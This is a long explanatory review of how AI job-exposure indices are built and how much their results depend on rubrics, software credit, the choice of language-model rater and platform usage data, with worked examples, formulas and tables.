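Alpha counts only what the model can do alone. Gamma, written as ζ in the 2023 paper, also gives full credit for what the model could do with added software, which may not exist yet. Beta gives half credit for this because such software takes further investment. The invented pharmacy technician spends 30% of the day on prescription entry (scored 1) and another 30% on customer questions and pill checks (scored 0.5), so alpha is 0.30, beta is 0.45 and gamma is 0.60.

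| Score | Average across occupations, human raters | US workers in occupations with at least half their tasks exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 0.14 | 3% |
| Beta | 0.30 | 19% |
| Gamma | 0.46 | 49% |

Beta produces the most quoted result, that around 80% of US workers could have at least 10% of their tasks affected and 19% could have at least half affected. The later version of *GPTs are GPTs*, published in *Science*, gives only the two ends of the range: 1.8% of jobs have over half their tasks exposed to a model with a simple interface, and just over 46% do when complementary software is added.

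The 19% is easy to misread because a job crosses the halfway mark on beta whenever its directly exposed tasks outnumber its unexposed ones, however large the E2 share. The three shares add up to 1, so the condition $e_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}e_2 > \tfrac{1}{2}$ simplifies to $e_1 > e_0$. A job with 6% of its tasks in E1, 4% in E0 and 90% in E2 has a beta of 0.51, so it counts as more than half exposed, although a language model alone can do little of the work. A job with 40% in E1, 45% in E0 and 15% in E2 has a beta of 0.475 and doesn't count.

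Survey researchers, writers, interpreters, public relations specialists and animal scientists are at the top of the human-rated beta list. The less predictable animal scientists were near the bottom of the 2018 ranking for machine learning. Jobs that depend on writing or programming score higher than otherwise similar jobs, while those that depend on science or critical thinking score lower. Exposure rises with the preparation a job requires, but dips slightly for jobs that need the most.

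### The ILO's question about full automation

In *Generative AI and Jobs*, Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues (2025) rated tasks for the ILO's index from 0 to 1, where 1 means that generative AI could do the task without a person. This scale separates tasks that AI could do alone from tasks it could only speed up.

They also chose different raters, surveying 1,640 people working in Poland, who each judged up to 35 tasks from their own broad occupational group. A smaller panel of experts reviewed a sample of the ratings and discussed the disagreements. An AI model then used the adjusted ratings to predict scores for the remaining tasks, including those in the international classification of occupations.

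Asking workers addresses the narrow range of the OpenAI annotators, but technicians, craft workers, machine operators and labourers answered "don't know" about 10% of the time, twice as often as everyone else. The survey's introduction described AI that writes, translates, programs and handles images, which gives machine operators little help in judging their own tasks.

On the ILO index, a quarter of the world's workers are in occupations with some exposure, but only 3.3% are in the highest of four "gradients". The share with some exposure is 34% in high-income countries and 11% in low-income ones. Clerical jobs score highest, and Gmyrek and colleagues had earlier found, using three language models as raters, that scores fall as work becomes more physical. This resembles the Eloundou pattern, although the test and task list differ. But the ILO index also leaves out other kinds of AI, such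 as image recognition in industry.

### Rebuilding the scores with seven models

*Who Counts as Exposed?*, by Mouchel and colleagues, returns to the E0 to E3 labels and measures how much the results depend on two choices within the index. The researchers had seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, rate all 18,796 pairs of occupation and task in O\*NET 30.2. The models came from six developers and used a rubric that the researchers had updated for 2026.

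One difference between the versions was whether the models were given context. In the versions with context, each model received up to five passages of news and research and six facts about working conditions, much as in the researchers' earlier experiment. It also had to split the task into two to five parts and label the whole task by the part that takes the most time. Without context, it saw only the rubric and short descriptions of the job and task.

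The other was calibration, which means choosing how much weight each model gets. The researchers either averaged the seven ratings equally or chose weights that brought the average as close as possible to records of Claude use, taken from Anthropic's observed exposure measure. Crossing the two choices gives four versions:

| Version | Average task score | US workers in occupations above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
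| Eloundou scores, rated by GPT-4 | 0.348 | 36.2 million (27.7%) |
| No context, equal weights | 0.465 | 69.0 million (52.8%) |
| No context, calibrated | 0.377 | 49.9 million (38.2%) |
| Context, equal weights | 0.311 | 39.0 million (29.9%) |
| Context, calibrated | 0.257 | 30.1 million (23.0%) |

The 27.7% in the first row is higher than the 19% in the 2023 paper at least partly because GPT-4 gave higher ratings than people did.

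Scores from the same seven models put either 30 million or 69 million workers above the threshold. Context lowers the scores considerably, but it doesn't make the ranking of tasks more accurate. The researchers checked the ranking by pairing a task that had recorded Claude use with one that didn't, and counting how often the first scored higher. The Eloundou scores were right 77% of the time and the four new versions 79% to 82%, compared with 50% for guessing. The two context versions were slightly less accurate than the other two new ones.

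Part of that gain comes from finer resolution, since an average of seven ratings can take many more values than 0, 0.5 and 1. When the researchers rounded the new scores to the same three values, the advantage across all tasks disappeared. It remained among the tasks that Eloundou and colleagues had scored 0.5 or more, where the old scores were right for 54% of pairs, barely better than guessing, and the rounded new ones for 60% to 64%.

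Calibration lowers the scores because about 92% of tasks have no recorded Claude use, so the model that gives the lowest ratings, Qwen3, fits best. Qwen3 received half of the total weight and two other models received none, but this isn't evidence that Qwen3 is the most accurate rater. The calibration target also depends on the scores it is used to check, because Anthropic counts Claude use only for tasks with an Eloundou score of at least 0.5.

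### Credit for software not yet built

The largest difference between the old and new labels is in E2 and E3. GPT-4 had put 41% of tasks in these two classes, and the new models with context put only 12% to 24% there. Yet six of the seven models gave E1 to more tasks than GPT-4 had. Whether the new index reports more or less exposure therefore depends on how much credit goes to tasks that need extra software or image capability. Mouchel and colleagues recalculated the number of exposed workers with that credit, which is one half in beta, set at five values from 0 to 1:

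| Credit for E2 and E3 | Eloundou scores | Context, equal weights | Context, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 million | 13.9 million | 8.6 million |
| 0.25 | 10.5 million | 23.9 million | 16.8 million |
| 0.5 | 36.2 million | 39.0 million | 30.1 million |
| 0.75 | 61.5 million | 46.0 million | 38.0 million |
| 1 | 74.1 million | 48.7 million | 45.0 million |

With the same labels, the share of workers counted as exposed under the Eloundou scores ranges from about 4% to 57%, depending on how much credit E2 tasks receive. The share more than triples when the credit rises from 0.25 to 0.5, because many occupations consist largely of E2 tasks and cross the 0.5 threshold together. The credit also affects how occupations rank. The calibrated index and the Eloundou scores have a rank correlation of 0.92 when E2 tasks receive half credit, but 0.54 when only direct exposure counts.

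Mouchel and colleagues conclude that no data can determine the right credit, since it depends on what the index is for. This seems correct for an index of what AI can do today. For an index of exposure in five years, though, the credit is closer to a forecast of how much of the missing software will exist by then, which can turn out right or wrong. Neither purpose gives a reason for a credit of exactly one half, so an index should come with results for several values, as Mouchel and colleagues recommend.

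### The shift toward higher-paid work

The new index also changes which workers seem exposed. At half credit, average exposure in the lowest-paid fifth of US workers falls from 0.177 on the Eloundou scores to 0.127 with context and equal weights, and adding calibration lowers it further to 0.086. In the highest-paid fifth, it falls from 0.498 to 0.493 and then to 0.418. The absolute gap between the two groups changes little (0.32, 0.37 and 0.33), but the ratio rises from 2.8 to 3.9 and then to 4.9.

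Calibration accounts for more of this than context does. In the versions without context, calibration alone raises the ratio from 2.9 to 4.7. Claude's users work mostly in computing and other knowledge jobs, so calibrating to their usage favours whichever model gives low scores to other kinds of work.

The shift would matter most to a retraining programme that used 0.5 as its cutoff. On the Eloundou scores, 4.7% of the lowest-paid fifth work in occupations above that line, compared with 0.5% on the calibrated index. In the highest-paid fifth, the share rises from 34.2% to 38.4%. Mouchel and colleagues recommend the equal-weight version for describing what AI can do. Even that version may lean toward office work, because the news articles and abstracts behind it cover AI in offices much better than in physical jobs.

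### Using 2023 scores in 2026

Many researchers still use the original ratings, but Lund and colleagues argue that the questions have changed. Eloundou and colleagues asked what a language model of early 2023 could help with, whereas policymakers now want to know which workers need protection, which regions are at risk and how labour markets will adjust.

Some of this reuse is fairly harmless. Humlum and Vestergaard used the scores to choose occupations for a study of chatbot adoption in Denmark. They needed only a list of jobs where chatbots might be useful, but they had to leave out occupations without a clear match between the American and international classifications. A British study by Serôdio relied on a similar conversion, which assumes that a job has the same tasks in Britain as in the United States. O\*NET has no separate category for the workers who help produce data for AI systems,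 many of them in poorer countries, so they have no score to convert.

Lund and colleagues also point to the age of the scores. The best models of mid-2026 scored 26% higher than GPT-4 on an index of benchmark results from the research group Epoch AI, but that percentage doesn't measure how many more tasks are exposed. Comparing the two rubrics is more informative.

The 2023 rubric describes a chatbot that answers questions about text. The 2026 rubric by Mouchel and colleagues describes a web-browsing agent that can also plan several steps ahead, fill in forms and manage email, using the worker's own logins. One worked example from 2023, booking a restaurant table, is rated E2 because someone could build software that connects the model to a booking site. The 2026 agent can make the booking itself. Looking up current facts was also E2 in 2023, and the agent can now do it without added software.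 On this reasoning, many tasks that received half credit in 2023 should now receive full credit.

The new ratings only partly support this. Of the 7,641 pairs that GPT-4 had labelled E2, the calibrated index raises 18% to E1, including lawyers' briefs and research on competitors' prices, but lowers 41% to E0. Of the 2,526 pairs GPT-4 had labelled E1, only 35% keep that label. AI can't have become worse at these tasks since 2023, so the reductions must come from the new raters, the stricter instructions and the averaging of seven ratings. Mouchel and colleagues note that the models they used as raters are much smaller than the leading systems being judged, which may make the raters too cautious.

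Some of the reductions are clearly corrections. GPT-4 had given E1 to flight attendants announcing delays and to telephone operators pressing buttons on a switchboard, though a chatbot was unlikely to halve the time either task takes. Other reductions are harder to accept, such as the fall in court reporters' score from 0.96 to 0.21, since AI transcribes speech well. The raters, the instructions and the technology all changed between 2023 and 2026, so the difference in scores can't be used to measure progress in AI.

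Updating the description of the model also doesn't change the halved-time test itself, which is applied to one task at a time. Lund and colleagues cite work by Demirer and colleagues, who model a job as a sequence of steps in which AI takes over runs of consecutive steps and firms regroup the rest into new jobs. In a pharmacy, an agent might check that a prescription is complete, enter it, compute the charge and prepare the insurance claim without handing the work back to the technician. A rater who scores each task separately would miss the time saved on handovers, and would give the same scores if the four tasks were scattered through the day among other work that only a person could do.

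## Does the choice of rater change the scores?

Rating thousands of tasks by hand is slow and expensive, so most builders of recent indices ask a language model to do it, sometimes with a one-line prompt. *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies* (2025), for example, builds an index by asking GPT-4o whether "AGI (e.g., large language models like GPT-4)" could do each task without human help. If a different model would have answered differently, the scores partly reflect the choice of rater rather than the job.

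### One rubric, several models

In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) changed only the rater, giving GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 the same Eloundou rubric and O\*NET task descriptions. Mean exposure ranged from 0.14 to 0.51 depending on the model, a 3.6-fold gap. Pairs of models agreed on only 57% to 73% of task labels, according to *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026).

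The models disagree even about well-known office jobs. Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* reports that Claude 4.5 rated accountants as highly exposed, while Gemini 2.5 ranked them much lower. The models also disagreed about advertising managers and chief executives. One model put 3% of occupations in the "high risk" group and another put 51%. Counting jobs above a cutoff exaggerates such gaps, but the models also differ in mean exposure, which doesn't depend on a cutoff.

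Yin and colleagues then used each model's scores in the same difference-in-differences study of employment, which compares how outcomes change over time for more exposed and less exposed groups. In the data on individuals, the largest estimate was 2.4 times the smallest. In the data on counties, one rater's scores gave a statistically significant negative effect and another's gave a positive but statistically insignificant one. In IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), Yin describes this as one model predicting job losses and another predicting gains. This slightly overstates the difference, since an insignificant positive estimate is also compatible with no effect. But a researcher who used only one of these models could have published either result without knowing about the other.

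### Why more data doesn't fix it

Random errors in a score do predictable damage. Let $x^*$ be a job's true exposure and $\beta$ the true effect of exposure on employment. If the rater's score is $x = x^* + u$, where $u$ is pure noise, then with enough data the estimated effect approaches

$$\beta \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(x^*)}{\mathrm{Var}(x^*) + \mathrm{Var}(u)}$$

Noise in the scores multiplies the estimated effect by a fraction between 0 and 1, so it moves the estimate toward zero but can't reverse its sign. A researcher who finds an effect with a noisy score can conclude that the real effect is probably larger.

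Yin and colleagues call the error they found "non-classical", meaning that it doesn't behave like this noise. A simple case shows how that can happen. Suppose a rater adds something to the score of every job that people can do from home, so that $x = x^* + \theta z$, where $z$ measures how easily someone can do the job remotely and $\theta$ is how much the rater's score reacts to it. Suppose also that remote jobs have been growing or shrinking for other reasons, with effect $\gamma$. If $z$ is unrelated to true exposure, the estimate approaches

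$$\frac{\beta\,\mathrm{Var}(x^*) + \gamma\,\theta\,\mathrm{Var}(z)}{\mathrm{Var}(x^*) + \theta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(z)}$$

Suppose, with invented values, that $\beta$ is −1, $\gamma$ is 1.5, and both variances are 1. Scores from a rater with $\theta = 0$ give the correct estimate of −1. Scores from a rater with $\theta = 1$ give +0.25, and a researcher using them would conclude that exposure creates jobs. A rater with $\theta = -0.5$, who marks remote jobs down, produces scores that give −1.4, which exaggerates the loss. A larger sample would make the wrong estimates look more precise without correcting them.

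Differences in scale cause a milder problem. If one model's scores spread half as widely as another's, the estimated effect per point doubles, so scale alone may explain some of the 2.4-fold gap. But stretching or shifting a score can't turn a negative effect into a positive one. For the county result to change sign, the raters must have disagreed about which places are more exposed, or by how much. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, also found non-classical error in scores based on AI platforms' conversation logs, so replacing the rater with usage data doesn't necessarily remove the error.

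### Same order, different marks

Language models also judge finished work, and researchers can compare their judgments with those of people who know the job. The model reads an AI system's answer to a workplace task and decides whether it is good enough to use. This is a more concrete question than whether AI could save time on the task.

Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, tested 33 combinations of model and prompting method on answers that workers with experience in the relevant occupation had already rated. The ratings came from the survey behind *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens et al., 2026). They run from 1 (needs complete rework) to 9, and an answer rated 7 or higher is usable without edits.

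When a worker preferred one of two answers to the same task, the median judge picked the same one 63% of the time and the best judge 66%, against 50% for guessing. This agreement is shallow, since a simple statistical model trained on other workers' marks reached 64% by looking only at the words in each answer.

The judges disagreed far more about how many answers were usable. Workers accepted 61.1% of the answers, Claude Opus 4.7 accepted 3.0%, and Llama 3.3, which gave nearly every answer the same mark, accepted 97.9%. Of the 33 judges, 29 gave lower marks than the workers on average. How well a judge ordered the answers was a poor guide to how strict it was. Opus and a specially trained judge were almost equally good at ordering, but their average marks were 4.4 points apart on the nine-point scale.

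In Lyu and Thompson's example, a paralegal marks five case summaries 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, and a judge marks them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Both put the summaries in the same order, but the paralegal would use three of them and the judge none. A judge's scores can differ from a person's by a constant without changing the order within a task, and the constant may vary from task to task. Since an occupation's score is an average over its tasks, a judge can order every pair of answers to the same task correctly and still rank the occupations wrongly.

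Lyu and Thompson changed the prompt of one specially trained judge so that it saw several answers together, along with marked examples. The judge's correlation with individual workers' marks rose from 0.21 to 0.26, but its correlation with the occupations' average marks fell from 0.25 to 0.09. The same pattern appeared on separate tasks and workers, under criteria they had fixed in advance. But the occupation averages rest on few marks and are very noisy, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

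Correcting the judges against workers' marks removed nearly all the average bias. The corrected scores still explained at most 8.5% of the variation in individual marks, and a single constant fitted to the workers' marks estimated the overall acceptance share about as accurately without any judge. The overall level therefore came mostly from the human marks. Only one worker marked each answer, so a disagreement could be the worker's mistake as easily as the judge's. But the same split between order and level appeared in a small check of the robot index, ROE, in *How exposed is work to robotics?* (2026), where seven people mostly gave higher ratings than the model but ordered the items similarly.

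### Nine raters on British jobs

Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Nine Raters, One Index*, asked which changes of rater matter for exposure scores and what researchers should do about them. They paired each of 44 work activities from a British survey, such as writing long documents or using physical strength, with each of 25 broad occupational groups. Nine models from Google, OpenAI and the Chinese developer of GLM rated all 1,100 combinations.

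Henseke and colleagues' rubric differs from the Eloundou rubric in two ways. A task counts as exposed if AI cuts the time it takes by at least a quarter, instead of by half, and the model assigns probabilities to the labels E0 to E3 instead of choosing one. The prompt also describes the occupational group. They then weighted the tasks by how important each surveyed worker said each task was.

The share of British jobs above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% to 38%, depending only on the rater, while mean exposure ranged from 0.29 to 0.46. The rankings were much steadier, with correlations between pairs of raters from 0.74 to 0.92. To find out what moves the rankings, Henseke and colleagues varied one part of the process at a time:

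| What changes | Consistency of the ranking (1 = identical) |
|---|---|
| Random seed, same model and prompt | 0.89 to 0.96 |
| Wording of the prompt | 0.85 |
| Version of OpenAI's model | 0.84 |
| Company | 0.76 |
| Version of Google's model | 0.75 |

Running the same model again is a poor test of a score's reliability, because differences between runs affect the scores least. Updating from one Google model to a later one changed the ranking as much as switching to another company's model did.

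Henseke and colleagues write the score that rater $r$ gives to task and occupation $c$ as

$$G_c(r) = G_c^* + b_c + \delta_c(r) + u_c(r)$$

Here $G_c^*$ is the true exposure, $u$ is error specific to one rating, $\delta$ is error that models from the same company or version share, and $b$ is error common to all the models. Averaging over several models reduces $u$ and $\delta$. In this study it raised the reliability of the ranking from 0.75 for one rater to 0.96 for nine. It does not reduce $b$, because comparing the models' ratings cannot distinguish an error they all make from true exposure.

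They carry the remaining disagreement into their results by running every analysis nine times, once per rater, and reporting the full range. They also average the nine estimates and combine two kinds of uncertainty with a formula that the statistician Donald Rubin devised for surveys with missing answers:

$$T = \bar{W} + \left(1 + \tfrac{1}{9}\right) B$$

$\bar{W}$ is the average sampling variance within each analysis, $B$ is the variance of the nine estimates, and $T$ is the total variance of their average. If the raters disagree, $B$ grows and the reported uncertainty widens. Henseke and colleagues treat the interval as a practical summary, since they picked the nine models by hand and it doesn't account for every model a researcher might have used.

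How much the choice of rater mattered depended on the result. After 2022, pay in a job three-quarters of the way up the exposure ranking fell by about 2% relative to pay in a job a quarter of the way up. All nine raters' scores showed a fall, and differences between raters made up only about 5% of the total variance. New job adverts fell by about 13% on the same comparison, again with all nine raters. But when Henseke and colleagues allowed remote work to have its own effect over time, seven raters' scores gave a significant increase, two gave a tiny decrease, and the average was indistinguishable from zero. Differences between raters then made up 98% of the variance. The researchers don't attribute either result to generative AI, since both trends began before ChatGPT.

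Exposure and the scope for remote work have a correlation of 0.82 across British occupations. Controlling for remote work removes most of what the raters agree on, which is that office jobs are more exposed than manual ones. The estimate then depends on finer differences between jobs, where the raters disagree most.

### How far a ranking can be trusted

The choice of rater seems to matter less to users who need only the order of jobs. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, which scores how feasible it is to train AI on each task by trial and feedback, compared three recent models as raters. One gave higher scores overall, but the models' occupation scores correlated at 0.97. Henseke and colleagues found that raising the time-saving threshold from 25% to 50% cut the share of jobs above 0.5 from 29% to 4% but left workers' ranking much the same (correlation 0.91). The percentile ranks that BLS uses for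 its career categories are therefore a sensible protection against strict and lenient raters.

However, the ranking is steadier in some studies than in others. Northwestern University reports that the rankings in the study by Yin and colleagues "barely correlate", which is hard to reconcile with correlations of 0.74 to 0.97 elsewhere. The rubric may explain part of the difference. When Henseke and colleagues gave one model the original Eloundou rubric, its ratings correlated at only 0.57 with its ratings under their own rubric, a lower correlation than between any two of the nine raters. The range of tasks probably matters too. Any sensible rater will put writing reports above lifting boxes, so a list that contains both can produce a high correlation even if raters disagree about the tasks in between.

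The British occupations fit this explanation. The three least exposed, which include construction labourers and warehouse workers, stayed within the bottom eight of 78 under every rater. Media professionals ranked third on average, but their rank ranged from 1st to 15th depending on the rater. So one model's ranking is a fair guide to whether journalists are more exposed than warehouse workers, but a poor one for comparing them with accountants. A retraining programme with a fixed cutoff or a headline about the share of jobs at risk depends on the scores themselves, not just the ranking, so the choice of model can determine the result.

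### Do raters give text tasks too much credit?

No study has compared raters' errors on text tasks with their errors on other tasks, so nobody knows whether language models over-credit text in particular. Answering that would require measured time savings for both kinds of work, because raters can agree and still be wrong. All nine of Henseke and colleagues' models put writing long documents near the top of the 44 activities and physical strength and stamina in the last two places. The models may all be right, at least about language models, or they may have learned the same opinions, since their training text probably includes years of articles about which jobs AI threatens. Yin and colleagues raise a related objection, calling the method circular because it uses the technology under study to measure that technology's reach.

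The British index correlates about equally with the human-rated Eloundou scores (0.76) and the GPT-4-rated ones (0.75), so it shows no sign of a bias that only machines have. But the people and GPT-4 used the same rubric and similarly brief descriptions, so they would share any mistakes these caused.

A one-line task description can mislead because it names an activity but not its setting. "Announce flight delays" sounds like a request to write two sentences, which a chatbot does well. In practice a flight attendant speaks to a full cabin while doing something else, and the missing setting may explain why GPT-4 mistakenly rated the task E1. Answering questions at a pharmacy counter has the same problem, since the customer may be holding up a bottle or pointing to a rash. If short descriptions inflate scores in this way, the effect would be largest for jobs that involve talking to people in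 person, such as receptionists, and much smaller for writers and programmers, who do work at a computer.

Gao and Huang (2026) object in *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability* that task-based ratings also ignore liability, compliance and physical safety. Much of this objection concerns adoption rather than capability. For example, a hospital's fear of lawsuits doesn't change how quickly a model can draft a discharge letter, though it may well determine whether anyone uses the draft.

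In the seven-model index covered earlier, adding articles as context lowered scores proportionally more for low-paid work. This suggests that using task descriptions alone inflates scores more for low-paid jobs than for office jobs, which is the opposite of a bias toward text-based work. But the finding is hard to interpret because the articles mostly covered office work, and a kitchen task's score might fall simply for lack of articles about AI in kitchens.

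Lyu and Thompson's model judges also mostly gave text work lower scores than workers did, which counts against the idea that models overrate AI's writing. But their data cover only tasks already screened as suitable for text, so they can't show whether the same judges would score other work higher or lower than workers do. A judge that scores finished answers strictly may also still give high scores when guessing from a task description.

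Physical tasks often score low because the rubric requires it, as with the Eloundou scores, so a different rater would not change the result. The rubric in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* also puts tasks with significant physical manipulation, specialised equipment or in-person contact in its lowest class of exposure to a text-only model.

AI raters could also drift toward text tasks as people use AI more, because newer models learn from descriptions of how people already use chatbots and may score those uses higher. Henseke and colleagues tested for this by comparing earlier and later models from the same company and checking whether ratings had risen most for tasks that people often bring to Claude. They found no significant drift in five of six comparisons. In the sixth, from Gemini 1.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro, ratings moved toward tasks with more Claude use, but the data can't show whether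 the newer model had absorbed reports of what people do with AI or understood the work better.

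## Does actual AI use give a less tilted picture?

The ratings covered so far are judgments about what AI could do, whether people or language models make them. AI companies now also publish data on what people ask their chatbots to do, and researchers have turned these data into exposure scores. The data replace some of the guesswork, but each company's data cover only its own customers, and the company usually has to infer from a conversation's text which job it relates to.

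### From a conversation to an occupation

The Anthropic Economic Index has published data on the use of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, in waves since December 2024. An automated classifier assigns each conversation in a sample to the O\*NET task it most resembles. A task's share of use is the percentage of conversations assigned to it, and an occupation's share is the sum of its tasks' shares.

At Microsoft, Tomlinson and colleagues (2025) took a similar approach in *Working with AI*. They used about 200,000 Copilot conversations from September 2024 and gave each occupation an applicability score from 0 to 1, according to Yin and Ogut. They matched conversations to 332 "intermediate" work activities, which are O\*NET's groupings of its detailed work activities. If a conversation matched several activities, they divided its weight equally among them. They also kept the user's goal separate from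 the AI's action. For example, when someone asks how to clear a jammed label printer, the user's goal is to fix equipment and Copilot's action is to give instructions.

It is tempting to read a task's share of conversations as the share of workers who use AI for it. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, explain why this is wrong. They write the number of chats about task $t$ as

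$$C_t = \omega_t \, a_t \, n_t$$

where $\omega_t$ is the task's share of work in the economy, $a_t$ is the share of workers doing the task who use AI for it, and $n_t$ is the number of chats each use takes. Suppose 1% of workers write grant applications and half of them use a chatbot, while 10% of workers answer routine emails and a tenth of them use one. If each use takes one chat, emails produce twice as many chats as grant applications, although the adoption rate is only a fifth as high. If a grant application takes eight chats, it produces four times as many as emails do. The definition of a chat matters here too, because the ChatGPT data count single messages, while the Claude and Copilot data count whole conversations.

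### How observed exposure works

*Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, March 2026) combines Claude usage records from August and November 2025 with the Eloundou scores to make a measure called observed exposure. A task counts only if its Eloundou score is at least one half and the Claude records show enough work-related use for it.

A task that passes both tests gets full weight where people hand it to Claude to complete, which Anthropic calls automation, and half weight where they work on it together with Claude, which it calls augmentation. In simplified form, the coverage of task $t$ is

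$$c_t = \mathbf{1}[\beta_t \ge \tfrac12] \cdot \mathbf{1}[u_t \ge u_{\min}] \cdot \left(a_t + \tfrac12 (1 - a_t)\right)$$

where $\beta_t$ is the Eloundou score, $u_t$ is work-related Claude use, $u_{\min}$ is the minimum, and $a_t$ now stands for the automated share of that use. The first two terms are 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. An occupation's observed exposure is the average of $c_t$ over its tasks, weighted by the share of time each task takes.

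The hypothetical pharmacy technician spends 30% of the day entering prescriptions. Suppose this work is common in Claude's usage records and 60% of that use is automated. The other 40% is augmentation, which counts half, so the task's coverage is 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8, and it adds 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 to the score. Customer questions take up 20% of the day. If Claude use for them is all augmentation, they add 0.10. If nobody uses Claude for pill checks, the technician's observed exposure is 0.34, compared with a beta of 0.45.

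The measure's main limitation is that actual use can't correct a 2023 rating that was too low. If raters gave a task an Eloundou score of 0, the formula sets its coverage to 0 however often people use Claude for it. Actual use can lower an occupation's observed exposure below its time-weighted gamma score, which is 0.60 for the technician, but can't raise it above that score.

This test removes little of the recorded use, since tasks with a score of 1 account for 68% of Claude use and tasks with a score of 0 for only 3%. These shares support the Eloundou ratings as a guide to the tasks people use a language model for, but not as a guide to AI in general, because a task that suits a robot or a camera would rarely appear in Claude's records.

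### The gap in computing jobs

Anthropic estimates that language models could theoretically speed up 94% of tasks in computer and mathematical occupations and 90% in office and administrative work. Observed coverage in computer and mathematical occupations is 33%. Computer programmers have the highest observed coverage of any occupation, at 75%, followed by customer service representatives. Data entry keyers have 67%.

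Some of the gap comes from the formula. If people used Claude for every feasible computing task but always worked alongside it, coverage would be only about 47%. The records also leave out programmers' use of ChatGPT, Copilot and other companies' models. So the 33% does not measure the share of computing work that involves AI, and it would fall if a firm switched from Claude to a competitor, even if the work stayed the same.

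Other parts of the gap are real. Eloundou and colleagues gave a score of 1 to the task of authorising drug refills and sending prescription information to pharmacies, but Massenkoff and McCrory found no Claude use for it. They accept that a model could speed up the task, but suggest that legal limits, special software and the need for human checks can hold back use in such cases.

The minimum-use test leaves 30% of US workers in occupations with zero coverage, including cooks, lifeguards and motorcycle mechanics. Zero coverage means that the occupation's tasks appeared too rarely in the sample, not that nobody in the job uses AI. A task may also miss the minimum because it is rare, even when Claude is widely used for similar tasks. Massenkoff and McCrory dealt with part of this problem by splitting the counts between tasks with nearly the same wording. They report that the ranking of occupations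 hardly changes when they vary many such choices. This is reassuring about the details of the method, but less so about its two main inputs, Claude's records and the 2023 ratings.

In 2026, Anthropic asked about 9,700 Claude users what share of their work AI could do entirely on its own. Their answers were generally higher than the observed exposure of their occupations and lower than the theoretical exposure. They used Claude regularly, so they probably knew what it could do, but their jobs may also have suited it better than the average job would.

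Anthropic further adjusts for whether Claude succeeds at the work and calls the result effective AI coverage. Relative to plain task coverage, this measure raises data entry keyers and radiologists but lowers teachers and software developers.

### Whose conversations are in the records?

Yin and Ogut argue that records from a platform mix two things, how exposed an occupation is and how many of its workers use that platform. They measure the second with a ratio:

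$$\psi_{o,p} = \frac{\text{occupation } o\text{'s share of conversations on platform } p}{\text{occupation } o\text{'s share of employment}}$$

Computer and mathematical occupations account for 3.4% of US employment but 32% of consumer Claude conversations, so the ratio of their usage share to their employment share is about 9. Among businesses that connect their own software to Claude, these occupations account for 52% of usage, a ratio of about 15. Food preparation accounts for 8.8% of employment and 0.7% of conversations, a ratio of about 0.08.

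In the simplest version of the model, an occupation's score on a platform is the ratio $\psi_{o,p}$ times its true exposure, plus errors. Two occupations with a true exposure of 0.4 would then score 0.8 and 0.2, before errors, if their ratios were 2 and 0.5. More conversations from the same platform would not close the gap, because they would come from the same kinds of users.

The records also change quickly. Between the first and fifth waves of the Anthropic data, 14 months apart, 42% of occupations moved to a different quarter of the exposure ranking. Yin and Ogut attribute this mainly to changes in who used Claude, such as the arrival of programmers after Anthropic launched the coding tool Claude Code. But Claude also went through five model versions in that time, and programmers may have come because the newer models wrote better code, in which case part of the movement is a real change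 in exposure.

Yin and Ogut divide each occupation's score by its ratio to remove the effect of the user base. Customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers then replace statistical assistants, computer programmers and actuaries at the top. This correction is probably too strong. Yin and Ogut note that applying it to a measure made up only of conversation shares leaves each occupation's share of employment, which has nothing to do with AI. Large occupations can therefore rise because of their size alone.

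Yin and Ogut report that customer service representatives rise 145 places after the correction, but Massenkoff and McCrory had already ranked them second. Yin and Ogut therefore seem to have corrected a version that differs from the published measure. In the published measure, use matters mainly through whether a task meets the minimum, so a platform's user base affects which tasks qualify and does not multiply the whole score.

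The basic objection still holds despite these doubts. If few cooks use Claude, a cook's tasks are less likely than a programmer's to reach the minimum, even if Claude would help both equally. This tilts the measure further toward occupations that already scored high on the 2023 ratings.

The recorded occupation may not be the user's own. Managers made up 23% of the people in Anthropic's survey, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of Claude sessions. A manager's request to fix a spreadsheet formula may well be classified as computing. The ratio $\psi$ therefore describes the work people bring to Claude and is only a rough guide to their occupations.

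### Asking workers directly

A survey of workers can avoid several of these problems, because it includes people who don't use AI and asks everyone for their occupation. Bick and colleagues surveyed about 5,000 American adults under 65 in each of four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026. They drew respondents from a paid online panel and weighted the answers to match the government's main labour survey.

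Employed respondents typed in their job title and saw the ten most important O\*NET work activities for that occupation. They ticked the activities they did in their own job, 4.7 on average, and then those for which they regularly used generative AI. An activity's adoption rate is the share of the people doing it who use generative AI for it. By May 2026, 45% of workers used generative AI for their job in some way.

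Adoption was highest for reading documents to gather technical information (61%), preparing research reports (61%) and designing integrated computer systems (60%). It was zero for driving vehicles to or at work sites, collecting biological specimens from patients and inspecting electrical systems for defects. This looks much like the pattern in the language-model indices. But adoption was also zero for recording service or repair activities, which sounds like a text task. Mechanics may fill in that record on a form in a few seconds, which would leave little time for a chatbot to save.

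The researchers then tested how much of the difference in adoption between occupations the older scores could explain:

| Exposure measure | Variation in adoption across occupations explained |
|---|---|
| AIOE, Felten and colleagues | 53% |
| Eloundou gamma, rated by GPT-4 | 50% |
| Eloundou beta, rated by GPT-4 | 40% |
| Webb, AI score | 23% |
| Eloundou alpha, rated by GPT-4 | 4.5% |
| Suitability for machine learning, Brynjolfsson and colleagues | 0.6% |

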